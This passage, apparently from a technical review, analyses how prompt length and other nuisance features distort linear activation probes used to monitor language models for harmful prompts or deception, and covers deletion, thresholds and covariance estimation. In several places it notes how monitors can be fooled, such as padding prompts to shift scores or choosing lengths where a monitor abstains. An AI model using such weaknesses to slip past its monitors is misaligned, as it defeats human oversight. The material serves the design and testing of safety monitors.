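The figures are AUROC. The original probe already scored 0.874 on the question about insider trading, which left little room for improvement. For the middle row, a language model read the training examples that scored highest and lowest on each component and judged whether the contrast would carry over to other kinds of deception. This needed no examples from the new datasets. The bottom row shows that dropping directions can greatly improve a probe, but it isn't a fair estimate of performance on new data, because its selection of directions used labels from the target dataset.

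Keeping the 19 components with the most variance did much worse on both datasets in the table, so the gain didn't come simply from using fewer directions. Keeping the components that the original probe weighted most was no better than keeping all of them. Yoo and Skapars interpret the results to mean that the probe relied on surface features of the role-playing data, which supports the basic idea behind deletion.

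The researchers didn't measure how any component or probe responds to length. They averaged activations over the model's response, and the typical length of that response may well differ between a role-play and a report on a trade. Some of the discarded components could encode length, but so could some of the 19 they kept.

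## Where the Gaussian and equal-covariance assumptions fail

Removing a nuisance direction requires weaker assumptions about the data than Fisher's formula does. By the LEACE theorem, making the class averages equal prevents linear probes from recovering the nuisance, whatever the shape of the distributions. But if activations aren't Gaussian, or long and short prompts have different covariances, Fisher's direction no longer gives the best classifier, and a nonlinear probe may still recover prompt length after the averages match. Even with a simple threshold, two groups of prompts with the same average score can have very different false-alarm rates.

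The loss of optimality is easiest to see in a probe for the target. If two Gaussian classes have means that differ by m and covariances Σ₀ and Σ₁, a linear score with weights w has an AUROC of Φ(wᵀm / √(wᵀ(Σ₀ + Σ₁)w)). Fisher's direction, computed with the average of the two covariances, therefore has the highest AUROC of any linear probe. But developers run monitors at low false-alarm rates, where another direction can be much better. This happens, for example, when harmful prompts average 1 higher on each of two uncorrelated coordinates, and the variances on those coordinates are 1 and 0.04 for harmless prompts but 0.04 and 1 for harmful ones.

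| Probe | AUROC | Harmful prompts caught at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Fisher's direction, (1, 1) | 0.92 | 36% |
| Second coordinate only, (0, 1) | 0.84 | 70% |

Harmless prompts barely vary on the second coordinate, so a low threshold on it is enough to avoid false alarms. Fisher's direction also includes the noisy first coordinate, so it needs a much higher threshold.

### Averaging makes long prompts less variable

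Averaging activations over tokens gives short and long prompts unequal covariances. If the token vectors are independent and have covariance C, the average of n of them has covariance C/n. Averages over 20 tokens then have 25 times the variance of averages over 500 tokens in every direction.

Deleting the length direction can equalize a probe's mean scores on short and long harmless prompts without equalizing its false-positive rates. Suppose both means are 0 after deletion, but the standard deviation is 1 for short prompts and 0.2 for long ones. A threshold of 1.64 flags 5 percent of the short prompts and practically none of the long ones, which would have to score more than eight standard deviations above average to exceed it. If the developer instead aims for 5 percent overall on an equal mix, the threshold is 1.28, and the probe flags 10 percent of short prompts and still practically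 no long ones.

This bias is the reverse of the one from maximum pooling, which gives long prompts more false alarms.

Prompt length can also be predicted from the difference in spread. Classifying a prompt as long if its score lies within 0.37 of zero, and short otherwise, is correct 82 percent of the time. With ten independent coordinates like this one, the squared norm of the vector would separate long from short prompts with an AUROC above 0.999, although no linear classifier could do better than chance.

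### How much correlated tokens reduce the effect

Neighbouring tokens share a topic and a style, so the real ratio is smaller than 25. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026), which deals with repeated attempts by a model at the same problem, gives the standard correction. If every pair of n samples has correlation c, their average is as variable as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)c)

independent samples. The table applies this to 20 and 500 tokens, with a threshold that flags 5 percent of short harmless prompts.

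| Correlation c | Effective tokens, short | Effective tokens, long | Variance ratio | Long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 500 | 25 | Practically none |
| 0.01 | 16.8 | 83.5 | 5.0 | 0.01% |
| 0.1 | 6.9 | 9.8 | 1.4 | 2.5% |

Even a correlation of 0.1 removes most of the effect. But the formula assumes that distant tokens are as correlated as neighbouring ones. If correlations died out quickly with distance, the variance would still fall roughly in proportion to 1/n.

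In *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026) measured how the correlation between token activations depends on distance in five open models, including Llama-3-8B and Gemma 2 9B. They used the average dot product between standardized activations a given number of tokens apart. It fell with distance, then levelled off at a value that was higher in later layers. Only this plateau remained when they shuffled the tokens' positions, so it reflects what the activations of a whole text have in common. The variance of an average over tokens therefore approaches a floor as prompts get longer, and this floor is also higher in later layers. However, their measure combines all directions. Token scores are probably much more correlated for a probe that responds to topic than for one that responds to punctuation, so a developer has to measure the correlation for their own probe.

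Activations also change over the course of a text. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) found in *Priors in Time* that activations occupy steadily more dimensions as token position increases. Up to 80 percent of an activation's variance lay in the space spanned by the previous 500, although 500 vectors would capture a fair share by chance. Long and short prompts therefore produce activations with different distributions, and their covariances can differ in shape as well as size.

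The content of the added text also matters. *Pooling and Semantic Shift* (2026) compared several ways of lengthening texts for a sentence-embedding model. Joining different sentences brought the averaged embeddings of different texts closer together than repeating one sentence did, which adds hardly any independent tokens.

The effect also appears in language models. *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant* (Mitra and Kumar, 2026) models each token vector as a shared vector plus independent noise, so averages over more tokens lie closer to the shared vector and to one another. In four code models, the ratio of text lengths alone explained 52 to 75 percent of the variance in a measure of how close other programming languages are to Python. In Mistral-7B, it explained 23 percent of the variance in similarity between English and French sentences, and 33 percent between English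 and German ones. A similarity measure without averaging showed almost no dependence on length for these sentence pairs, so averaging is the likely cause.

### False alarms in detectors of AI-written text

Studies of AI-text detectors have directly measured how false alarms vary with passage length. Many of these detectors average a statistic over tokens, just as a linear probe on averaged activations averages token scores. *How Short Is Too Short?* (Janga and Zhan, 2026) tested three such detectors on passages of 10 to 200 tokens. One scores a passage by the average log-probability of its tokens, and its scores on human passages had a standard deviation of 1.37 at 10 tokens and 0.42 at 200. The variance therefore fell about 11-fold, whereas it would have fallen 20-fold if the tokens were independent. A constant correlation of only 0.005 between the tokens' log-probabilities would produce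 the 11-fold drop, though a difference between early and late tokens could contribute.

They also derive how the false-alarm rate drifts. If a threshold gives rate α at n₀ tokens and the average score doesn't depend on length, the rate at n tokens is

1 − Φ(z√(n/n₀))

where z is the point that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability α. A 5 percent threshold set at 200 tokens should flag 36 percent of human passages at 10 tokens. Binoculars, a detector whose average score barely depends on length, flagged 29.4 percent.

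The log-probability detector flagged only 1.0 percent of human text at 10 tokens, because its average score for that text was much lower, at −5.48 instead of −3.46. Removing that shift while leaving the standard deviations unchanged would raise the false-alarm rate at 10 tokens to about 31 percent, according to a Gaussian calculation. Deleting a nuisance direction could likewise raise a safety probe's false-alarm rate on short prompts if a shift in the average had been offsetting their greater spread.

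In the Google DeepMind test of cyberattack probes described earlier, the averaging probe's false-alarm rate on very long prompts was about half its rate on short ones. If the tokens had been independent and the averages equal, the rate on long prompts would have been practically zero. Correlation between tokens could explain the gap, but the long prompts also differed in content.

### Massive activations and outlier dimensions

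Some coordinates of an activation are far too large for a Gaussian distribution. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) dates their discovery to a 2021 study of GPT-2, which found a few of them. Researchers in 2024 named the most extreme values massive activations. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes these from outlier dimensions, which are whole coordinates with unusually large values. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) describes massive activations as concentrated at a single token position and nearly the same for every input.

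Recent models still have extreme activations. Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models*, ran 5,000 texts through 24 open models. In 20 of them, at least one coordinate exceeded 100 in absolute value and was more than 1,000 times the median for its token. The largest value in Gemma-3-27b-it was 696,320, while the median coordinate of the same token was 31.2. Three of the four Qwen3.5 models, whose largest values were between 122 and 956, did not meet the second condition. Peaks were 14 to 23 times lower in models that send each token through a few specialized subnetworks than in comparable models that don't. Because activations vary this much between models, developers should measure them in the model they are using.

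Averaging over tokens makes a massive activation encode prompt length. Suppose one coordinate is 10,000 at the first token and near zero at every other. Its average is 500 for a 20-token prompt and 20 for a 500-token prompt, so dividing 10,000 by the average recovers the length. This relationship is nonlinear, and deleting the mean difference between short and long prompts doesn't remove it. If long prompts average 480 lower than short ones in this coordinate and 1 higher in a second, ordinary one, then after deletion a probe that uses the second coordinate must also add 1/480 of the first. Padding a prompt from 10 to 40 tokens lowers the first coordinate from 1,000 to 250 and the probe's score by about 1.6, which is more than the gap of 1 that deletion was meant to remove.

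The simplest remedy is to exclude the outlier token from the average. In *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026) discarded their probes' scores at the first position of each text because those scores tended to be abnormally high.

Extreme values in only a few examples also distort Σ. If 1,000 activations have two independent coordinates of variance 1, changing one activation to (1000, 1000) raises the estimated variances to about 1,000 and the estimated correlation to 0.999. If the class averages differ by (1, 0), Fisher's formula now gives a direction close to (1, −1), because the second coordinate seems to contain the same noise as the first. The other 999 examples have no shared noise to cancel, so their AUROC falls from 0.76 to 0.69. Outliers also affect deleting a mean difference. With 500 examples per class, the altered one shifts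 its class average by 2 in both coordinates, twice the real gap. Clipping extreme values before estimating Σ or the mean difference limits the damage.

### Normalization and clusters

Most language models normalize activations before each layer uses them. A common method, RMSNorm, divides a vector by the root mean square of its coordinates and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned constant. One massive activation can dominate the root mean square. If 4,095 coordinates have size 1 and one has size 10,000, the divisor is about 156, and the division shrinks every ordinary coordinate to about 0.006. The Σ of normalized activations is therefore very different from the Σ of raw activations, so it matters which a probe is trained on.

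Before the learned constants are applied, normalized vectors all have the same length, so they lie on a sphere and can't be Gaussian. If x is one of these vectors rescaled to length 1, removing its component along a unit direction v leaves a vector with squared length 1 − (vᵀx)². A quadratic probe can therefore recover the size of the removed component. In thousands of dimensions, one coordinate usually contributes little to the length, so this leak matters mainly for massive activations. IsoAct avoids it by rescaling the rest of the vector after changing the nuisance coordinate.

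Prompts also form clusters by topic or template, and a Gaussian fitted to all of them can hide a group with a much higher false-alarm rate. Suppose 10 percent of harmless prompts use a template that raises their average score from 0 to 2, and scores within each group have a standard deviation of 1. The overall average is 0.2 and the overall standard deviation is 1.17, so the Gaussian threshold for 5 percent false alarms is 2.12. The actual rate is 6 percent, but the probe flags 45 percent of prompts with the template and 1.7 percent of the others. Janga and Zhan found a smaller gap at 50 tokens, where a single threshold for the log-probability detector flagged 13.2 percent of human passages from Wikipedia and 0.8 percent from news articles.

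Fisher's discriminant can also miss a nuisance direction when the data forms clusters. Suppose extra length moves programming prompts up along some direction and chat prompts down by the same amount. If both kinds are equally common, the overall mean difference between long and short prompts is zero, so the method finds no direction to delete, yet padding any single prompt still changes its score. Developers can detect this by estimating the length difference separately within each major topic or template.

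### Length on a curve

Deleting a single direction removes length information only if length moves activations along a straight line. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), the most detailed study of how a model represents a count, found a curve. It examined how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku determines where to break lines in fixed-width text, which requires tracking how many characters the model has written since the last line break.

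The researchers averaged the activations after an early layer for each value of this count from 1 to 150. The averages formed a twisting curve, and it took six principal components to capture 95 percent of their variance. A linear regression on the activations still predicted the count with an R² of 0.985, so a high R² does not show that the encoding is a straight line. When the researchers replaced the six-dimensional part of an activation with the average for another count, the model put the line break in a different place, so it uses the curve in its computation.

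Gurnee and colleagues explain the curve as a way to keep neighbouring counts distinguishable. Placing 150 counts on a straight line would require either very long vectors or very small steps between counts. Normalization makes this worse because it discards a vector's length and keeps only its direction, which is almost the same for all points far out on a line. A curve can keep neighbouring counts apart without longer vectors.

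Dunefsky and colleagues found the same geometry in Llama-3.1-70B when the model tracks how close a string is to its expected end. Their curves lie in the vectors that attention heads compare to weight earlier tokens, whereas safety probes are usually trained on other activations. Both studies cover only short counts, of up to 150 and 49 characters respectively. It is still unknown whether the length of a whole prompt lies on a similar curve.

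Linear probes can predict length during the answer as well as at the end of the prompt, as described earlier. Merzouk and colleagues predicted the number of tokens left at every position of Llama-3.1-8B's answers to school mathematics problems, with an average error of 37 tokens, compared with 70 for the best constant guess. This success doesn't establish that the encoding is straight. As the character count demonstrates, a linear probe can also work on a curved encoding, because it needs only one direction in which the curve rises steadily.

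For example, suppose prompt lengths are spread evenly from 0 to 500 tokens, and the activations lie on a half circle, with a prompt of n tokens at (cos θ, sin θ), where θ = πn/500. Linear regression predicts length from these activations with an R² of 0.986, almost exactly the figure for Claude 3.5 Haiku. The difference in mean activation between prompts above and below 250 tokens points along the first coordinate, as does the vector of regression slopes, so deleting that direction leaves the second coordinate unchanged.

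| Prompt length | Average first coordinate (deleted) | Average second coordinate (kept) |
|---|---|---|
| 0–125 tokens | 0.90 | 0.37 |
| 125–250 tokens | 0.37 | 0.90 |
| 250–375 tokens | −0.37 | 0.90 |
| 375–500 tokens | −0.90 | 0.37 |

After deletion, the second coordinate still separates medium prompts from very short and very long ones. A comparison with only two bins doesn't reveal this. The coordinate has the same distribution in short and long prompts, so even a nonlinear classifier can't tell the two bins apart. If a safety probe gives the coordinate a weight of 1, padding a prompt from 60 to 250 tokens raises the score by 0.63, and padding it further to 500 lowers the score again.

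More bins help because they supply more directions to delete. Three bins would be enough for the half circle. A curve like the one in Claude 3.5 Haiku would need at least seven to cover its six main dimensions, and the remaining 5 percent of the variance might still be readable. Gurnee and colleagues warn that such subspaces may also contain other features, so a developer should check how much of the target's signal each extra deletion removes. The developer can test the deletion by fitting the directions on one set of bins and then looking for remaining differences between bins with other boundaries.

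### Separate thresholds by length

Setting a separate threshold for each range of lengths corrects unequal false-alarm rates. Janga and Zhan did this by ranking the scores of human passages of the same length and placing the threshold so that about 5 percent exceeded it. Over 300 random splits of the data, the average false-alarm rate was between 4.93 and 5.02 percent for every detector and length. This method doesn't assume Gaussian scores. Thresholds that did assume them flagged only 1.1 to 3.2 percent of human passages for Binoculars, whose scores are skewed.

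The length ranges have to be narrow. With a single threshold for all passages of 10 to 100 tokens, Binoculars flagged 10.6 percent of human passages at 10 tokens and 1.4 percent at 100. Each range also needs its own harmless examples. The chance that n independent scores all fall below the true 95th percentile is 0.95ⁿ, which first drops below 5 percent at n = 59. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026), a paper on activation monitors for AI agents, gives 59 as the minimum number of examples for setting a threshold at a 5 percent false-alarm rate with 95 percent confidence. At a 1 percent rate the minimum is 299, so five ranges need about 1,500 examples. Collecting that many is practical for ordinary prompts, but perhaps not for very long agent transcripts.

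A smooth correction needs less data. The variance of harmless scores at n tokens may be roughly b + a/n, where b is the variance that remains at large n because of correlation. If so, a developer can estimate both constants, divide each score's distance from the average by √(b + a/n), and use one threshold for all lengths. This works only if the scores have a similar shape at every length.

Neither correction makes short prompts easier to classify. With its thresholds corrected, Binoculars detected 59.1 percent of AI-written passages at 200 tokens but only 10.5 percent at 10 tokens. Janga and Zhan propose giving no verdict where detection is too weak. This would be risky for a safety monitor, since an attacker could choose a prompt length at which the monitor gives no verdict. Such prompts should go to another check.

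### Quadratic discriminants and nonlinear erasure

The textbook response to unequal covariances is quadratic discriminant analysis, which gives each class its own covariance. For equally common Gaussian classes, the optimal score is

½(x − μ₀)ᵀΣ₀⁻¹(x − μ₀) − ½(x − μ₁)ᵀΣ₁⁻¹(x − μ₁) − ½ ln(|Σ₁| / |Σ₀|)

With 4,000 coordinates, each covariance matrix has about eight million separate entries to estimate. A more serious problem for safety probes is that the quadratic score can still use prompt length after the nuisance direction is removed. If the harmful prompts in the training data are longer, their averaged activations vary less, and the classifier will treat a small spread as evidence of harm. Quadratic discriminants are therefore a poor choice when length is the nuisance, unless the developer balances the lengths first.

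Quirke and Belrose (2025), in *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features*, propose matching the classes' covariances as well as their averages. They extend the LEACE theorem to show that no quadratic classifier can then beat a constant prediction. Their method, QLEACE, gives every class the same average and covariance while changing the data as little as possible. For example, suppose short and long prompts are equally common and have standard deviations of 1 and 0.2 along one coordinate. QLEACE gives both a standard deviation of 0.6 by multiplying short prompts' deviations from their average by 0.6 and long prompts' by 3.

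QLEACE needs the class label of every new example. When the label is prompt length, the tokenizer can supply it. But if length is split into two bins, the adjustment jumps at the boundary, so one extra token could multiply a prompt's deviation by 3 instead of 0.6. An attacker could exploit this. QLEACE also leaves traces of the label in finer features of the distribution. In Quirke and Belrose's experiments on images, some advanced networks eventually learned to use these traces and ended with a lower loss than on the original data. A linear probe is less likely than a deep network to pick up these traces, but Quirke and Belrose still call the known quadratic methods "unreliable".

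A variant of QLEACE avoids labels by deleting the directions in which the class covariances differ most. Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, learn a projection that makes the entire distributions of the classes as similar as possible. They measure the difference with a Gaussian kernel, which gives zero only if the distributions are identical. Because this doesn't guarantee equal averages in practice, one version applies LEACE first. They report that their method erases gender and dialect from text embeddings better than earlier nonlinear methods, and note that kernel versions of linear erasure don't fully remove the information.

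Projection can't correct the difference in variance that comes from averaging activations over tokens. If short prompts have 25 times the variance of long ones in every direction, they still have 25 times the variance in every direction the projection keeps. Only deleting the whole activation would make the distributions equal. A correction has to use the token count to adjust either the activations or the threshold.

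### Whether a linear probe needs only linear protection

Once deletion has made the class averages equal, these failures don't affect a linear probe's average scores, because the probe can't compute squares or follow curves. *LEACE* proves that equal class averages give every linear classifier statistical parity, which here means the same average output for each class. This is enough for a developer who only wants long and short harmless prompts to have the same average score.

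But a monitor compares the score with a threshold, which isn't a linear operation. In the first averaging example, the probe has perfect parity in this sense but flags 5 percent of one group and almost none of the other. Many deployed probes also have nonlinear parts before the threshold, such as attention weights or a small neural network. The guarantee covers only the groups whose averages the developer equalized. If those groups were short and long prompts, for example, it doesn't cover medium-length prompts or each topic separately.

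Linear deletion is still a sensible first step because what it misses is easy to measure. After training the probe, the developer can run it on harmless prompts of five or more lengths in each common template, then compare the average scores and false-alarm rates. If the averages differ, the deletion missed part of the nuisance. If only the false-alarm rates differ, separate thresholds are a better fix than more deletion.

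## Estimating Fisher's direction from too few examples

Fisher's formula can fail even when activations are Gaussian with the same covariance for long and short prompts, because a developer has to estimate that covariance from examples and the estimate may be poor. Shen and Dong consider this the main weakness of classical LDA.

### Why the estimated covariance has no inverse

For activations with 4,096 coordinates, the covariance matrix has 4,096 × 4,097 / 2 = 8,390,656 distinct entries. Suppose the developer estimates them from 1,000 long and 1,000 short prompts. The estimate, S, depends only on how each activation deviates from its class average. The deviations of the long prompts add up to zero, so they span at most 999 dimensions, as do those of the short prompts. S therefore has rank at most 1,998 and no inverse. In the remaining dimensions, of which there are at least 2,098, S shows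 no within-class variation, although new prompts do vary there.

Fisher's criterion divides by the within-class variance, so these dimensions look perfect because the training prompts have no within-class variance in them. Let δ̂ be the estimated mean difference, and let v be its component perpendicular to every within-class deviation. All the long training prompts then have the same score along v, all the short ones share another score, and the gap between the two is ‖v‖². The same happens if the developer shuffles the length labels, because 2,000 points in 4,096 dimensions can be separated this way under practically any labelling. Perfect separation of the training prompts is therefore no evidence that v is related to length.

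Two common workarounds use different parts of δ̂. One adds a very small ridge term λI to S. As λ approaches zero, the direction (S + λI)⁻¹δ̂ turns towards v. The other uses a pseudo-inverse, which inverts S only in the dimensions where it is nonzero, so the result has no component along v. In the limit, the two workarounds give perpendicular directions from the same data.

Qu (2026), in *Exact Degeneracy Under Balanced k-Shot Sampling*, found an extreme case in a kernel version of discriminant analysis. When every class has the same number of examples, the method's pseudo-inverse removes exactly the subspace that contains all the differences between classes. In one variant, the matrix that should supply the directions is zero, so rounding errors determine the result. Switching between 16, 8 and 1 processor threads changed that variant's accuracy by up to 57 percentage points. When a ridge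 replaced the pseudo-inverse, the number of threads made no difference.

### Ridge terms and shrinkage

A larger ridge limits how much the formula can favour directions that only appear to have no variance. The formula multiplies the part of δ̂ along an eigenvector of S by 1/(e + λ), where e is the estimated variance in that direction. Let s² be the average within-class variance per coordinate. With λ = 0.001s², a direction with no estimated variance gets about 1,000 times the weight of one with average variance. With λ = s², it gets only twice the weight. As λ grows further, the weights approach equality and the result approaches the direction of the mean difference.

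Shrinkage replaces S with (1 − γ)S + γs²I, a mixture of the estimate and a covariance that is equal in every direction. This gives the same direction as a ridge if γ = λ/(λ + s²), so λ = s² means an equal mixture. The Ledoit–Wolf method uses a formula to choose the γ that minimizes the expected squared error of the covariance estimate. But Shen and Dong point out that a more accurate covariance isn't necessarily the best for classification, and it may not be the best for deletion either.

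A calculation shows how much the estimate matters. Suppose the activations are Gaussian with 4,096 uncorrelated coordinates of variance 1, and the mean activations for long and short prompts are 2 apart. The true Fisher direction is then the difference between the means, and it separates long from short prompts with an AUROC of 0.92. The table gives approximate results for directions estimated from 2,000 prompts, unless otherwise stated. The last column shows how well the best possible linear classifier could still predict length after the developer deletes each direction.

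| Direction | AUROC on its training prompts | AUROC on new prompts | Best length reader after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny ridge, shuffled labels | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.92 |
| Tiny ridge | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.90 |
| Pseudo-inverse | 0.95 | 0.66 | 0.91 |
| Ridge with λ = s² | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.89 |
| Mean difference | 0.99 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Mean difference, 50,000 prompts | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Mean difference, 1 million prompts | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.54 |

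With 2,000 prompts, even deleting the estimated mean difference, δ̂, does little to protect against length. The deletion makes the two averages equal on the developer's prompts, but each of the 4,096 coordinates of δ̂ contains sampling error, and together these errors outweigh the real difference. Adding prompts helps far more than choosing a better ridge. Labeled prompts are easy to get for length, and a million ordinary prompts would normally also make S invertible. They are harder to get for a nuisance such as tone, which a person or another model must label.

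Estimating Fisher's direction from real activations may take fewer prompts than in this example, because their variation concentrates in fewer directions. Their coordinates are also correlated, so the covariance contains useful information that the example leaves out.

### The same family in three language models

In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker tested this family on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. They estimated directions for whether an answer is true and whether a review is positive, using fewer examples than the activations have coordinates. They tried 13 ridges from 0.001s² to 1,000s² and the plain mean difference, and evaluated each direction on held-out texts.

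Detection was best near λ = s², with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the mean difference. Using the covariance clearly helped, but only with enough regularization. In a further test with ten layers of each model, neither the smallest ridge nor the mean difference ever came within one standard error of the best AUROC. Sadeghi and Becker point out that, with so few examples, a vanishing ridge gives the component v rather than Fisher's direction. Their results therefore don't show how well the true Fisher direction would do.

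The effect of a ridge depends on its size relative to s², which was about 0.01 in Llama and between 4,000 and 7,000 in Gemma. A ridge of 1 is about 100 times s² in Llama, which gives nearly the mean difference. In Gemma the same ridge is less than a thousandth of s², which is close to no regularization. A developer who copies a default value from one model to another could therefore switch from heavy regularization to almost none, or the reverse.

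The best ridge for detection, λ = s², is also a poor choice for deletion. With it, the cosine between the estimated Fisher direction and the mean difference was 0.25 to 0.46. For a nuisance with the same geometry, deleting that direction would leave 89 to 97 percent of the mean difference's length.

δ̂ can also be flawed. In Gemma, the mean difference had an AUROC of 0.60 for truthfulness and 0.63 for sentiment, which Sadeghi and Becker attribute to a large component that doesn't carry the concept. Sampling error can produce such a component. If one coordinate has a standard deviation of 10,000, its average difference between two classes of 1,000 prompts has a standard error of about 450, which could easily outweigh a real length difference in the other coordinates. Clipping extreme values helps reduce this error too.

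### When ignoring correlations is better

*Some theory for Fisher's linear discriminant function* (Bickel and Levina, 2004) compares estimating correlations with ignoring them. It considers two Gaussian classes with the same covariance, where the number of coordinates grows much faster than the number of examples. In the worst case, the error rate of Fisher's rule with a pseudo-inverse approaches 50 percent. A rule that ignores correlations and divides each coordinate's mean difference by its variance can still do much better than guessing, provided the class averages are not too hard to estimate.

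The cost of ignoring the correlations depends on K, the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue of the correlation matrix. The simpler rule keeps at least a fraction

2√K / (1 + K)

of the separation between the classes that the true Fisher direction achieves, measured in standard deviations. This is 80 percent for K = 4 but only 6 percent for K = 1,000. Activations can have very strong correlations, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the simpler rule works well for safety probes. It did in Mohammad and Bayazıt's detector of harmful prompts, where it far outperformed the full covariance without regularization.

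Whether shrinkage helps also depends on the model that produces the vectors. Qu classified texts from four datasets using 2 to 10 labelled examples per class, and compared LDA with Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage to the nearest-centroid rule. This rule assigns a text to the class whose average embedding is closest, so for two classes it is a probe along the mean difference. Shrinkage LDA beat it in all 16 settings on embeddings from E5-Mistral, which have 4,096 coordinates, by an average of 7.1 percentage points, but lost in all 16 on embeddings from BGE-large, which have 1,024.

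The number of coordinates doesn't explain the reversal. On a dataset of 77 kinds of banking query with five examples of each, shrinkage LDA scored 76.0 percent on E5-Mistral, while nearest centroid scored 60.2 percent. After Qu reduced the embeddings to 1,024 coordinates, the scores were 75.4 and 63.3 percent. Qu suggests that distances between E5-Mistral's raw embeddings are a poor guide to meaning and that using the covariance corrects this, but did not measure the geometry directly. A developer should therefore compare shrinkage with the plain mean difference on the model that the probe will monitor.

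*Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (Chen, Kur and colleagues, 2026) shows how badly a small ridge can fail. Its detectors are trained on safe responses only. One sorts the responses into clusters, reconstructs each activation from a few features, and measures the Mahalanobis distance of the reconstruction error using a separate covariance for each cluster. Like Fisher's discriminant, this method inverts a covariance matrix. The table gives its AUROC for detecting unsafe responses at four ridge sizes, along with the AUROC of a simpler score that doesn't fit a covariance to each cluster's errors.

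| Model | λ = 0.0001 | λ = 0.01 | λ = 0.1 | λ = 1 | Simpler score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.602 | 0.738 | 0.793 | 0.786 | 0.794 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.426 | 0.653 | 0.885 | 0.890 | 0.896 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.576 | 0.785 | 0.897 | 0.904 | 0.912 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.691 | 0.703 | 0.710 | 0.879 | 0.914 |
| GPT-oss-20B | 0.544 | 0.546 | 0.552 | 0.577 | 0.818 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 0.785 | 0.782 | 0.776 | 0.749 | 0.904 |

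On Ministral, the smallest ridge made the detector worse than guessing. Ministral's clusters averaged about 3,300 training examples, fewer than the 4,096 coordinates in each activation, so most of the covariances probably had no inverse. New responses, safe or unsafe, vary in the dimensions that the training examples don't cover, and a tiny ridge makes that variation dominate the distance. Only Gemma did best with the smallest ridge, and even there the simpler score was much better.

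Chen and colleagues also tested a single covariance estimated from all of the roughly 165,000 safe training examples. With that covariance, the smallest ridge they tried, 0.00001, gave the best AUROC for all six models, so small ridges are evidently fine when the developer has enough data.

### Checking the direction

The first check is how well the estimated direction predicts length on prompts not used to estimate it. In the calculation above, the direction estimated with the tiny ridge scored perfectly on its training prompts even when the labels were shuffled. If the developer also uses held-out prompts to choose the ridge, the final check needs a third set of prompts. With very few examples, choosing the ridge this way may be impossible. When Qu had two examples per class, each training fold contained only one per class, so the within-class covariance was zero and every ridge gave the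 same score.

A mean difference can be the right direction to delete even if it predicts length poorly, so it needs a different test. The developer can split the prompts in half, compute δ̂ on each half, and take the cosine between the two directions. A low cosine means that δ̂ is mostly sampling error. In the calculation, the cosine would be about 0.20 with 2,000 prompts in total and 0.86 with 50,000.

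The developer should then repeat the whole procedure with a random direction and with shuffled length labels. Shuffling is the stricter comparison because directions from shuffled labels tend to point along the same few high-variance dimensions, where sampling error is largest. Sadeghi and Becker saw this when they transferred mean differences between models. After they shuffled the first model's labels, the cosine between the transferred difference and the second model's real mean difference had a 95th percentile between 0.12 and 0.66, depending on the models and the concept. For random directions in 4,096 dimensions, that percentile is about 0.03.

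After deleting the direction, the developer needs to train and test the length classifier on prompts that weren't used to estimate that direction. The developer also needs a baseline from the same kind of classifier, trained on equally many prompts before deletion. Without this baseline, a low score after deletion might only mean that the classifier had too few examples to find the remaining length information.

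Unchanged accuracy on the target is weak evidence that deletion worked. In a 4,096-dimensional space, a random direction accounts on average for 1/4,096 of a vector's squared norm, so deleting one barely affects a harmfulness probe or its reliance on text length. The developer has reason to believe the deletion worked only if it makes text length much harder to predict from the activations than deleting a direction estimated from shuffled labels does.
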